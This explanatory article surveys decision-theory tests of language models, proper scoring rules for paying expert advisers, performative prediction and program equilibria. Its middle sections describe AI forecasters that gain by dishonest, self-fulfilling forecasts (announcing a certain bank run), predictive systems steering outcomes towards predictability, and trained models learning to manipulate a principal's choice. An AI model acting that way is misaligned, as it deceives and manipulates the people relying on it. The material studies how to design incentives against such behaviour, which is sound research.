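In two informal tests, every language model took one box. The first was reported in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* in June 2025. The second, reported in *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* in early 2026, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven also gave the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. Both tests consisted of a handful of conversations rather than systematic trials, and the wording may have influenced the answers.

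The 2026 test also replaced the $1 million with $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi then switched to taking both boxes, which the post treats as a sign that they had not been reasoning from principle. But EDT also recommends switching, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, for taking one box and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010, for taking both. Grok departed from EDT by taking one box despite getting roughly the same figures.

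Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a larger test using the 2024 questions. Models with better capability scores again agreed more with EDT. Capability scores and agreement with EDT also rose when a model used more computation on its answers.

However, these models may favour a theory other than EDT. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory (FDT) or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

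One of the 12 was XOR blackmail. A company may be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter demanding $100 million if and only if there is no scandal and the company will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. But paying can't prevent a scandal. If scandals have a 1% chance, a company that always pays loses 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million, or $100.5 million on average, and one that always refuses loses $1.5 million. Mythos 5 refused, but it recognised the problem from a well-known paper on FDT and recalled which answer the paper defends, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would do in a case it hadn't read about.

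In the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, people who worked on the dataset explained that it can't easily separate EDT from FDT. The two theories agree on nearly all of its questions, so a trend towards one is equally a trend towards the other. Of the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, they judged sixteen "confounded", meaning a model might pick the CDT answer for some other reason. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will learn to behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 always answered no, which counts towards CDT but might only mean that it saw no duty to raise the matter.

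On 13 of the 17 remaining questions, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so a hidden preference for FDT can't explain why Opus 4.7 departed from EDT on those. The dataset's makers are considering adding questions on which EDT conflicts with theories that judge whole policies in advance.

The capability questions have become too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly in August 2026. The index combines these questions with two harder tests. In one, models rate 1,461 arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, and according to Epoch AI, the score measures how closely their ratings track those of experts. The other tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A. Claude Opus 5 had the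 highest overall score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The leading models can therefore apply the competing theories almost perfectly, but they are worse at judging the kind of arguments that might decide between them.

### Training that favours causal decision theory

Developers could change these attitudes without meaning to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point and the defector got 2.

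The model answered each prompt 16 times. The experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced answers that beat the group's average. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator averages (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47, and a defector averages (12 × 2)/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. This continues until every answer defects and scores 0, although each would score 1 if they all cooperated.

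This method rewards CDT because it compares acts against nearly the same set of opponents, as if the choice were no evidence of what the copies do. Regret minimisation has the same bias. A BRIA facing an exact copy that always made the same choice would instead find that the hypothesis "cooperate, and expect the payoff for mutual cooperation" was accurate.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not had this training, each named FDT in all 100 attempts. Companies are unlikely to train their models on games this simple, and the shift towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied environments. The experimenters also think that further training might easily reverse it.

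## Paying an expert for a recommendation and a forecast

A consultant recommends a project to a company and forecasts how well it will do. The company follows his advice, so nobody learns how the other projects would have turned out, much as the learning agents built from auctions see only the reward from the option they choose. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how to pay the consultant so that he earns the most by giving honest advice and an honest forecast.

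In their model, a principal wants to choose, from several acts, the one with the highest expected utility. An expert knows more than she does but is also uncertain of the outcome. He recommends an act and gives a probability for each of its possible outcomes. She takes the act, sees the outcome and pays him by a formula she fixed in advance. This formula, called a decision scoring rule, can depend only on his report and on what she observes. It is proper if recommending the best act and forecasting honestly always maximizes his expected payment.

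### Why rewarding accuracy fails

Paying for a forecast alone is an older problem with a good solution. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a rule that is equivalent to paying a forecaster twice the probability he gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all his probabilities. If the true probability of rain is p and he reports q, he can expect

p² + (1 − p)² − 2(q − p)².

The expert's expected payment is highest when the probability he reports, q, equals the probability he believes, p. If he thinks rain has a 70% chance, he expects 0.58 if he reports 70% and 0.50 if he reports 90%.

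The rest of the formula, p² + (1 − p)², increases as the weather becomes more predictable. A weather forecaster can't change how predictable the weather is, but an expert who chooses the act can affect how predictable the outcome is. John McCarthy explicitly assumed in his 1956 paper on scoring that neither the forecaster nor the principal could influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes.

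Suppose the best project will earn 0, 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, while closing the business will certainly earn 0. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 2 × 1/4 − 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 for the project and 1 for closing. The expert therefore recommends closing the business and correctly forecasts earnings of 0.

An expert can still gain by lying if the principal asks him for a forecast for every act and then chooses one herself. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Act A succeeds with probability 50% and act B with probability 25%. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. If he is honest, the principal takes A and his expected score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If he forecasts B honestly but claims that A has only a 20% chance, she takes B, so his forecast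 for A is never tested and his expected score is about −0.56.

### What a proper rule can reveal

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a proper rule can give the expert a positive reason to be honest only about which act is best and what that act's expected utility is. It can't give him a reason to reveal, for example, the variance or the probability of a particular outcome.

The proof begins with two acts, A and B, that have the same expected utility. Honest forecasts for them must earn the same expected payment. Suppose instead that an honest forecast for A earned noticeably more than one for B, although both acts had an expected utility of 10. If B improved slightly, to 10.01, its expected payment would change only slightly too, so the expert would still recommend A even though B was now better.

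Suppose the recommended project will certainly yield 10, and the expert considers claiming that 0, 10 and 20 are equally likely. Let c be the expected payment for an honest forecast with a mean of 10. If his claim were true, he would expect c. The claimed distribution puts one third of the weight on a certain 10 and two thirds on a coin toss between 0 and 20, so c is a weighted average of what he would expect to be paid for the claim in those two cases. Neither amount can be above c, because an honest forecast would earn c on average in each case and a false one can't earn more. Both must therefore equal c, so he expects the same payment for the false claim as for an honest forecast.

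The principal can still punish an expert who gave an outcome zero probability if that outcome occurs. When there are only two possible outcomes, the expected utility determines their probabilities, so she loses no information. She could also learn more from an expert who cared about accuracy only as a tie-breaker between equally good acts, but a single sum of money can't create that preference.

### Selling shares in the project

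A similar argument about averages shows that the payment must be a linear function of the utility the principal obtains. If the expert reports an expected utility of r and the outcome turns out to be worth y, a proper rule pays him

f(r) × y − g(r),

where f(r) is never negative. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this as a sale of shares. The expert buys f(r) shares in the project for a total price of g(r), and each share pays him 1 for every unit of utility the principal obtains. Once he owns shares, he wants her to take the best act.

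She sells the shares at a rising price to learn what he expects from that act. If he thinks a share is worth 10, he keeps buying until the next one costs 10, so the price at which he stops reveals his estimate. The price schedule must be the same whichever act he recommends, or he might recommend an act because its shares were cheap. Apart from some edge cases, every proper rule is equivalent to such a sale. One version of the proof uses a general result about truthful reporting from Frongillo and Kash's *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012).

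In the simplest schedule, the price of the next share equals the number he already owns. Buying r shares then costs r²/2, so the rule pays ry − r²/2. If the project's true expected utility is m, he expects

rm − r²/2 = m²/2 − (r − m)²/2,

which is highest when r = m. For a choice between a project with a mean of 10 and one with a mean of 8, his expected payments are:

| True mean of the project he recommends | Reports 8 | Reports 10 | Reports 12 |
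|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| 8 | 32 | 30 | 24 |

The expert does best by recommending the better project and reporting a forecast of 10. Unlike Brier's rule, which rewards him for recommending a predictable project, this rule rewards him for recommending a valuable one.

As written, the rule pays the expert more than the project earns. A real principal would multiply every payment by a small factor such as 1/100, which doesn't affect the expert's incentives. The expert also bears some risk, since if the better project is a coin toss between 0 and 20, he receives 150 or owes 50 before this scaling. The theory assumes that he cares only about his average payment, and this particular rule assumes that expected utilities are positive.

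Sometimes the principal will learn something herself before she acts, such as whether a competitor has cut its prices. The expert can recommend an act for each thing she might learn and buy shares that pay only if she learns it. She can also sell him securities that pay a fixed sum if she learns a particular thing and nothing otherwise. His purchases reveal how likely he thinks she is to learn it.

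### Several experts

The same device works for a group of experts, because each expert can treat the others' reports as information the principal will learn before she acts. Each expert states what he knows, gives a recommendation for every report the others might make, and buys shares. If the others are honest, he can't gain by lying.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved a converse. Suppose a mechanism must work whatever the experts know, and the other experts can't rule out in advance any report that one expert might make. That expert's pay must then follow a proper decision scoring rule. In particular, he must not be able to short-sell the project (hold a negative number of shares and so profit if it does badly), because he would then gain by steering the principal towards a bad act.

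This makes the scheme unlike a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Traders can bet in either direction and earn money by moving the price towards the truth, so someone who agrees with the current price expects to earn nothing. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed running one such market for each possible act and cancelling the trades on acts the principal doesn't take. Othman and Sandholm's example shows why traders might then lie about an act to stop her from taking it.

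Selling shares removes that temptation but spreads the rewards less fairly. Under a rule that gives every expert a reason to report his estimate honestly, an expert expects to be paid even if his information turns out to be useless, and he may earn at least as much as one who completely changes the principal's decision. The only solution Oesterheld and Conitzer see is to set each expert's reward by how much the principal would have paid in advance for that expert's information.

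The restrictions are weaker if the principal knows more about what each expert knows. In one example, an expert sometimes knows for certain which act is best, and the principal follows his recommendation whenever he says he knows. In those cases, a second expert's forecast can't influence her choice, so she can safely use Brier's rule to pay for it.

### Paying for research

An expert who already had the relevant information and no other interest in the decision would prefer to give honest advice even if he were paid only a trillionth of the profits. He might need a much larger share to be willing to gather the information in the first place. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who doesn't know what research her experts could do or what it would cost them. She wants to limit her regret, which is the gap between what she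 gets and what she could get if she knew everything the experts know and could direct their work.

With one expert, suppose the right research would raise her expected profit by H, and she gives him a fraction a of the profits. Two cases are the most costly:

- The research is free. She could have kept the whole of H, so she gives away aH needlessly.
- The research costs him slightly more than aH. He doesn't do it, so she loses almost H − aH.

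The larger of these losses is smallest when a = 1/2, so she should give him half of the profits, and her regret can then reach half of H. With n experts, she should give each one 1/(n + 1) of the profits, and her regret can reach n/(n + 1) of H. Four experts would get a fifth each, and her regret could reach 80% of H. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, without further assumptions, every other contract has a higher maximum regret.

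With several experts, the guarantee covers only the equilibrium that is best for the principal. There may be another equilibrium in which no expert does research because each expert's findings would be useless without the others'.

Identical experts shouldn't always get identical shares. Suppose two experts can obtain the same findings at the same cost, and the project is worth nothing to the principal until she has all the findings it needs. Her regret, as a fraction of H, is then:

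| Situation | Each gets 1/3 | One gets 2/5, the other 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings are free | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| She needs one finding, which costs slightly more than the larger share is worth | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| She needs two findings, each costing slightly more than the smaller share is worth | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Equal shares protect her more than necessary in the last case, so she can take from one expert and reduce her worst loss.

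These contracts give the expert a fixed fraction of the profits, so they have the disadvantage of not rewarding him for forecasting. But rewarding forecasts can distort his research. Suppose a project is the best choice whether its true mean is 8 or 12, and each is equally likely. If a forecast r and an outcome y earn the expert ry − r²/2, he expects to be paid 50 without learning the true mean and (32 + 72)/2 = 52 if he learns it. He would therefore spend up to 2 on research that can't change the decision. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, paying a fixed fraction is the only way to keep an expert honest without ever making him prefer irrelevant research to relevant research.

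A fixed fraction can also leave the expert owing money if the project makes a loss. The principal can't use this scheme with experts who are protected from such debts, unless she can always walk away from a project at no cost.

### Random choice and experts with a stake

A principal can learn much more if she is willing to choose partly at random. Othman and Sandholm had studied a principal who always takes the act that looks best. Chen and Kash developed the randomized alternative in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* and in later work with colleagues. The expert gives a forecast for every act, and the principal takes each act with some positive probability, though she usually takes the one that looks best. She computes the Brier score of his forecast for the act she takes and divides it by the probability she gave that act. If she takes an act 1% of the time, she multiplies the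 score by 100 when she does. His expected reward is therefore the same as if she had tested all his forecasts, so he has no reason to steer her.

Randomizing reveals the full range of outcomes for every act, which shares can't do, and allows markets that work much like ordinary prediction markets. But the principal must sometimes take an act she believes is bad, and her payments become very large when she takes one she had almost ruled out. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad act at random. Shares are better for a principal who will always take the act that looks best.

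An expert may also care which act the principal chooses, perhaps because he owns stock in one of the suppliers. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier devised scoring rules that compensate for such an interest, so that the expert still does best by reporting his true beliefs. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume the expert has no such interest, which is a strong assumption for a consultant and perhaps for an AI system.

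### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Oesterheld described how the theory applies to AI in a comment under Hudson's *Announcing* (2022), an invitation to a reading group on mechanism design and AI safety. Suppose a system both predicts and acts, and its developers reward it for accurate predictions. It may then act to make the world more predictable, even if people would prefer another outcome. A proper decision scoring rule would reward it according to how much people valued the result. Oesterheld wrote that his own motive for the work was decision-making under logical uncertainty. He drew on the logical induction of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which uses ideas from prediction markets to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

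A system that only makes predictions can have the same problem if people read its predictions. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that influence the events they describe. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate once announced, and treat this as the standard of honesty.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if the forecaster announces 60%, and each percentage point he adds to the announcement raises that chance by 0.4 points. The only honest forecast is 60%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.52. But if he announces 80%, the chance rises to 68% and his expected score rises to 0.536, the highest he can get, even though his forecast is 12 points too high.

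In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are therefore 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.82 for both 10% and 90%, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the harmless 10% forecast. The AI scores highest by dishonestly announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true probability of a run to 94.6% and gives the AI an expected score of 0.892.

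Their general results are mostly discouraging. For almost every smooth way the world might respond to a forecast, the forecast with the highest expected score isn't exactly honest unless it gives some outcome zero probability. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the forecasts with the highest expected score were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

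In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating yes-or-no events, and had constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in the paper's model. The principal who buys advice also has an advantage over the newspaper, because she knows how she will respond to the forecast, while the newspaper may have little idea how its readers will.

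Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing how the system chooses its forecasts. It could repeatedly pick the forecast that best fits the world its previous forecast would produce, until the forecast stops changing. In the bank example, it would reach 10% from any starting point below 60%, and 90% from any starting point above that. The final forecast is honest, and the system never chooses between 10% and 90% to raise its score. The newspaper may still announce 90% and cause a run, but only because the process started above 60%.

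### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters, who each predict the outcome of every act. For each act, the principal believes the most favourable forecast, and she then takes the act that looks best. After she acts, each forecaster receives his accuracy score minus the average score of the others.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, a forecaster no longer gains by falsely giving A a 20% chance, because the other forecaster says 50% and the principal still takes A. His expected score is about −0.92 and the other forecaster's is −0.69, so he loses the difference, about 0.22. If he instead exaggerates B's chances to 60%, the principal takes B, but he expects to lose about 0.25. An act that is easy to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster has a reason to favour it.

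Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the principal takes the act she would prefer if she knew the truth, and each forecaster honestly reports the full distribution of that act's outcomes. Paying a single expert in shares elicits less information. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, acts and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve Hudson's result.

Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks on a problem with eight acts and eight outcomes. Models trained only for their own accuracy learned to influence the choice. Their forecasts across all the acts improved at first but then became less accurate, and the user's utility stopped rising. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and utility both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

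The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A reader of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a forum post about the method, asked whether competitors might try to make the world less predictable. Forecasters with equal knowledge would gain nothing by doing so, but a better-informed forecaster might try to steer the principal towards the acts his rival knows least about.

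Hudson objects that decision scoring rules require the principal to specify her utility function, which is often difficult. This is easier than it sounds, since she only has to rate the one outcome she gets, whereas the principal in Hudson's setup has to compare whole probability distributions. Hudson's objection that the outcome might change what the principal values or prevent her from reporting it honestly is more serious for a powerful AI system. An adviser with shares in her reported utility would profit from bringing that about.

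### When advice influences its own evaluation

Companies might also ask a language model to read the advice, choose an act and judge how well it went. An adviser could then write a report that affects both the decision and the judgement. Della Penna's *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes that the decision may use all the advice, but the evaluation that sets an adviser's pay should not depend on that adviser's own report.

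Della Penna also calculates how much influence an honest payment scheme can tolerate. Let γ be how much more an adviser expects to earn by honesty than by lying when he can't influence the evaluation. D is how much he cares about the decision for other reasons, L is the most that a different evaluation could change his pay, and ε measures how far his report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations. He has no reason to lie if

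γ > D + 2Lε.

With γ = 10, D = 5, L = 20 and ε = 0.1, γ exceeds the right-hand side, which is 9, so the adviser does better by being honest. If the adviser had a larger interest in the decision, with D = 50, the principal could restore honesty by paying fifty times as much, because γ and L would grow while D stayed the same. But higher pay wouldn't help if the adviser had too much influence over the evaluation. If ε were 0.3, 2Lε would be 12, which exceeds γ, and higher pay would raise both in proportion.

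Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an observer can tell which of two people is better informed when only one of them decides. For example, a government acts and an opposition says what it would have done, but voters see only the results of the government's choices. Each side cares only about being judged the better informed. Some way of scoring the results over many decisions identifies the better-informed side if both announce their choices at the same time, but no such score works in general if one side can respond to the other's choice.

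Even when the test works, it gives the government a reason to choose acts that make it look well informed over acts that do the most good. Babichenko proved that, with two options, no score can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and choosing at random already secures half.

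## Programs that read each other's code

A principal has to pay an expert to be honest because she can't see what he knows. When the players are programs that can read each other's source code, they can sometimes do without such payments, because each can check what the other will do and respond accordingly.

Game theorists model programs that read each other's code using a program game. Each player in an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and then outputs an action for its player. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only their own program.

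A player who submits a program chooses a whole policy in advance, so nobody has to ask what is rational from inside the game. In a second podcast interview, Filan's *49* (2026), Oesterheld said that this makes the question less philosophical, but that nobody has fully worked out how the programmer's perspective relates to the program's.

### Cooperating only with copies

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Starting in the 1980s, several economists and computer scientists independently found the same program for this game. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1.

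Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, gave the idea its name and its best-known theorem, building on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

Tennenholtz's theorem is a folk theorem. It states that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

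- The players could produce these payoffs by each choosing an action, possibly at random but independently of one another.
- Each player gets at least her minimax payoff, the lowest amount the others can hold her to when she replies as well as she can.

The minimax payoff in this prisoner's dilemma is 1. To sustain any payoffs above it, the players submit programs that carry out the agreed strategies when all the source code is as agreed, and punish anyone whose code is different.

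This includes some very unequal agreements. One player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium when programs that ignore their input play it. Game theorists often welcome folk theorems, but Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about them because they allow many outcomes that are terrible for some players.

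The bigger practical problem is that programs written by different people are rarely identical. Two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one is written as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if they are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect". To cooperate, the players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

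A program could instead examine what the opponent's code does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues studied programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, both searches will find a proof, so both programs will cooperate and P will be true. The proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots then find that proof and cooperate.

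The argument does not depend on cooperation being good for the players. A program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect would defect against its copy for the same reason.

The original argument assumes an unlimited search, but Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proved in 2019 that it also works for programs that stop after checking all proofs up to a sufficient length. The two programs don't need the same limit. Unlike copy-checkers, they also cooperate when their code has harmless differences.

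Proving anything about an opponent is much harder when its behaviour comes from a large neural network. A FairBot defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, even if the network would have cooperated. PrudentBot, a more sophisticated prover that tries to exploit opponents that cooperate unconditionally, has to prove that a FairBot would not cooperate with a program that always defects. It can do this only by assuming that the FairBot's proof system is consistent, which that system can't prove about itself. Designers may therefore have to coordinate on proof systems as well.

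### Copying what the opponent would do

Running a program is usually easier than proving something about it. A program can simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's action, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld solved this problem in his 2019 paper with a program called εGroundedFairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post about finding an alternative, implements it in a few lines of Python.

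When two of these programs play each other, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one of them cooperates without running a simulation. The probability of at least k simulations is (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows, so the process ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or nine if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the move it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

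Could a player do better by submitting something else? Suppose her program defects with probability d against Oesterheld's. His program defects only if it runs a simulation and sees her program defect, which has probability e = (1 − ε)d. The simulation uses fresh random numbers, so the two programs' actions are independent, and her average payoff is

3(1 − d)(1 − e) + 5d(1 − e) + de = 3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d².

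If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the amounts subtracted from 3 can be negative, so she does best by never defecting. If ε is above 1/3, she does better by defecting occasionally than by never defecting, because the program too often cooperates without checking her program.

| How often she defects | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1/3 | ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Half the time | 2.43 | 2.83 | 3.13 |
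| Always | 1.40 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

The program resembles tit for tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld showed how to turn other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move into programs in the same way, including strategies for other two-player games. Each program has the same strengths and weaknesses as its strategy. Tit for tat scores slightly less than an opponent who always defects, and so does the program based on it, which averages 1 − ε against the defector's 1 + 4ε.

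Simulators and provers can also cooperate with each other, which Oesterheld examined in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). One kind of prover cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's simulator, which either cooperates immediately or copies the prover. The prover therefore cooperates, and so does the simulator.

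Filan objected that the program also cooperates with one that cooperates unconditionally, which earns it 3 when it could have had 5. Oesterheld replied that the opponent's author might have chosen at random from a series of programs: the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that meets the unconditional cooperator might then be in a simulation run by a later program in the series, and would lose by defecting. He conceded that in a real tournament, where many entrants barely understand the rules, exploiting unconditional cooperators is probably right.

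### Why a third player causes trouble

With two opponents, the program would naturally simulate both. If ε is 0.1, each run then starts 1.8 new ones on average, and those start 3.24 more. Let h be the probability that a run eventually finishes. Either it stops immediately or both of its simulations have to finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below one half, the smaller solution is the correct probability, so if ε is 0.1, the program finishes one time in nine.

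Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this problem and is enough in some games. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a program that copies one of the others at random can sustain cooperation, because a player who sees any defection can punish everyone by defecting. This approach fails in games where the punisher has to know who defected first.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with three players who are, in effect, a referee and two workers. Each worker can cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives that worker 8 and the others nothing. The referee can do nothing or move 3 from one worker to the other.

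| What the players do | Referee | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A defects and nobody responds | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| A defects and the referee fines A | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| A defects, B defects in response, and the referee fines A | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| A defects, B defects in response, and the referee fines B | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Worker A is deterred from defecting only if B defects in response and the referee also fines A. But if the referee simulates only B and sees it defect, B may be defecting unprovoked or punishing A. If the referee fines the wrong worker, the money goes to the one who defected unprovoked.

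### Making every simulation stop together

The solution Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer found was to control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. They treat a program as deterministic, with an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. In the simpler setting, all players receive the same shared list, and each also has a private one. Each program contains a policy for a repeated game, meaning a rule that chooses an action after any record of earlier rounds. It works as follows:

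1. Count the shared numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. For each t from 1 to T, run every player's program, including this one, on the shared list with its first T + 1 − t numbers removed. Record the resulting actions as round t.
3. Apply the policy to the record of rounds 1 to T, and output the action it chooses.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 2. For round 1, the program runs every player's program using the list from 0.04 onward. These runs have no earlier rounds to simulate, so they act immediately. For round 2, it runs every player's program using the list from 0.35 onward. These runs have T = 1, so they simulate round 1 and respond to it. The program then responds to both rounds, as if it were playing round 3.

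Every simulation has fewer rounds behind it than the program that started it, so the process must end. It also ends if the players chose different values of ε, because no program can continue past a number below every player's ε. Cooper and colleagues prove that it still ends if one player submits a different kind of program, provided that program meets conditions such as never simulating itself and directly starting only finitely many simulations.

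A program can't detect whether it is choosing the real action or a simulated one, so it can't behave well only in simulations. Similarly, players in a repeated game that might end after any round can't tell which round is the last.

Private random numbers would undermine this arrangement, because a simulated toss of a private coin needn't match the real one. So if a simulated program reads its private list, the record shows a special mark instead of the program's action, and the other programs can punish it. No general method can determine whether private numbers affected a program's output, so the other programs check only whether it read them. Oesterheld admits that this can be awkward. A player who has to choose a password, for example, has a good reason to choose it privately.

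With these programs, the players can achieve any average payoffs above their minimax payoffs, including ones that require coordinating through the shared random numbers. In the referee's game, the other players can hold the referee to a payoff of 0 and each worker to 5, so for a small enough ε, there is an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and gets 6. The proof translates a folk theorem for repeated games into programs. The result is as broad as Tennenholtz's, but it doesn't depend on the exact text of anyone's program.

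In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton had already found a way to make programs with several opponents stop together. Their programs call a shared device that coordinates when they stop, and can directly read the probabilities with which other programs choose their actions. The programs of Cooper and colleagues get only one sampled action at a time, and need neither that device nor one that simulates all the players jointly.

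### When the players have no shared random numbers

Without a shared list, each program can use its own list for all its simulations. The algorithm is otherwise almost the same and still ends, but each program simulates a different imaginary game. One opponent's simulation might show Alice defecting and both opponents punishing her, while the other's shows everyone cooperating. Only one of them would then punish Alice in the real game.

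This doesn't matter in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's action. Average payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions coincide. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, their programs can sustain any above-minimax payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently.

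The referee's game is one of these. Suppose worker A defects with probability q, gaining 5 each time. The referee and worker B each see this with probability at least (1 − ε)q, and each then costs A 3 by responding. A's average gain is at most

5q − 6(1 − ε)q,

which is negative if ε is below 1/6. The two punishments don't have to happen at the same time, because A's losses simply add up.

In other games, the punishers have to act together. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates sharing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate can instead defect and try to take 14, which leaves the cooperators with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. If only one does and another pirate defects, the lawyer has no effect.

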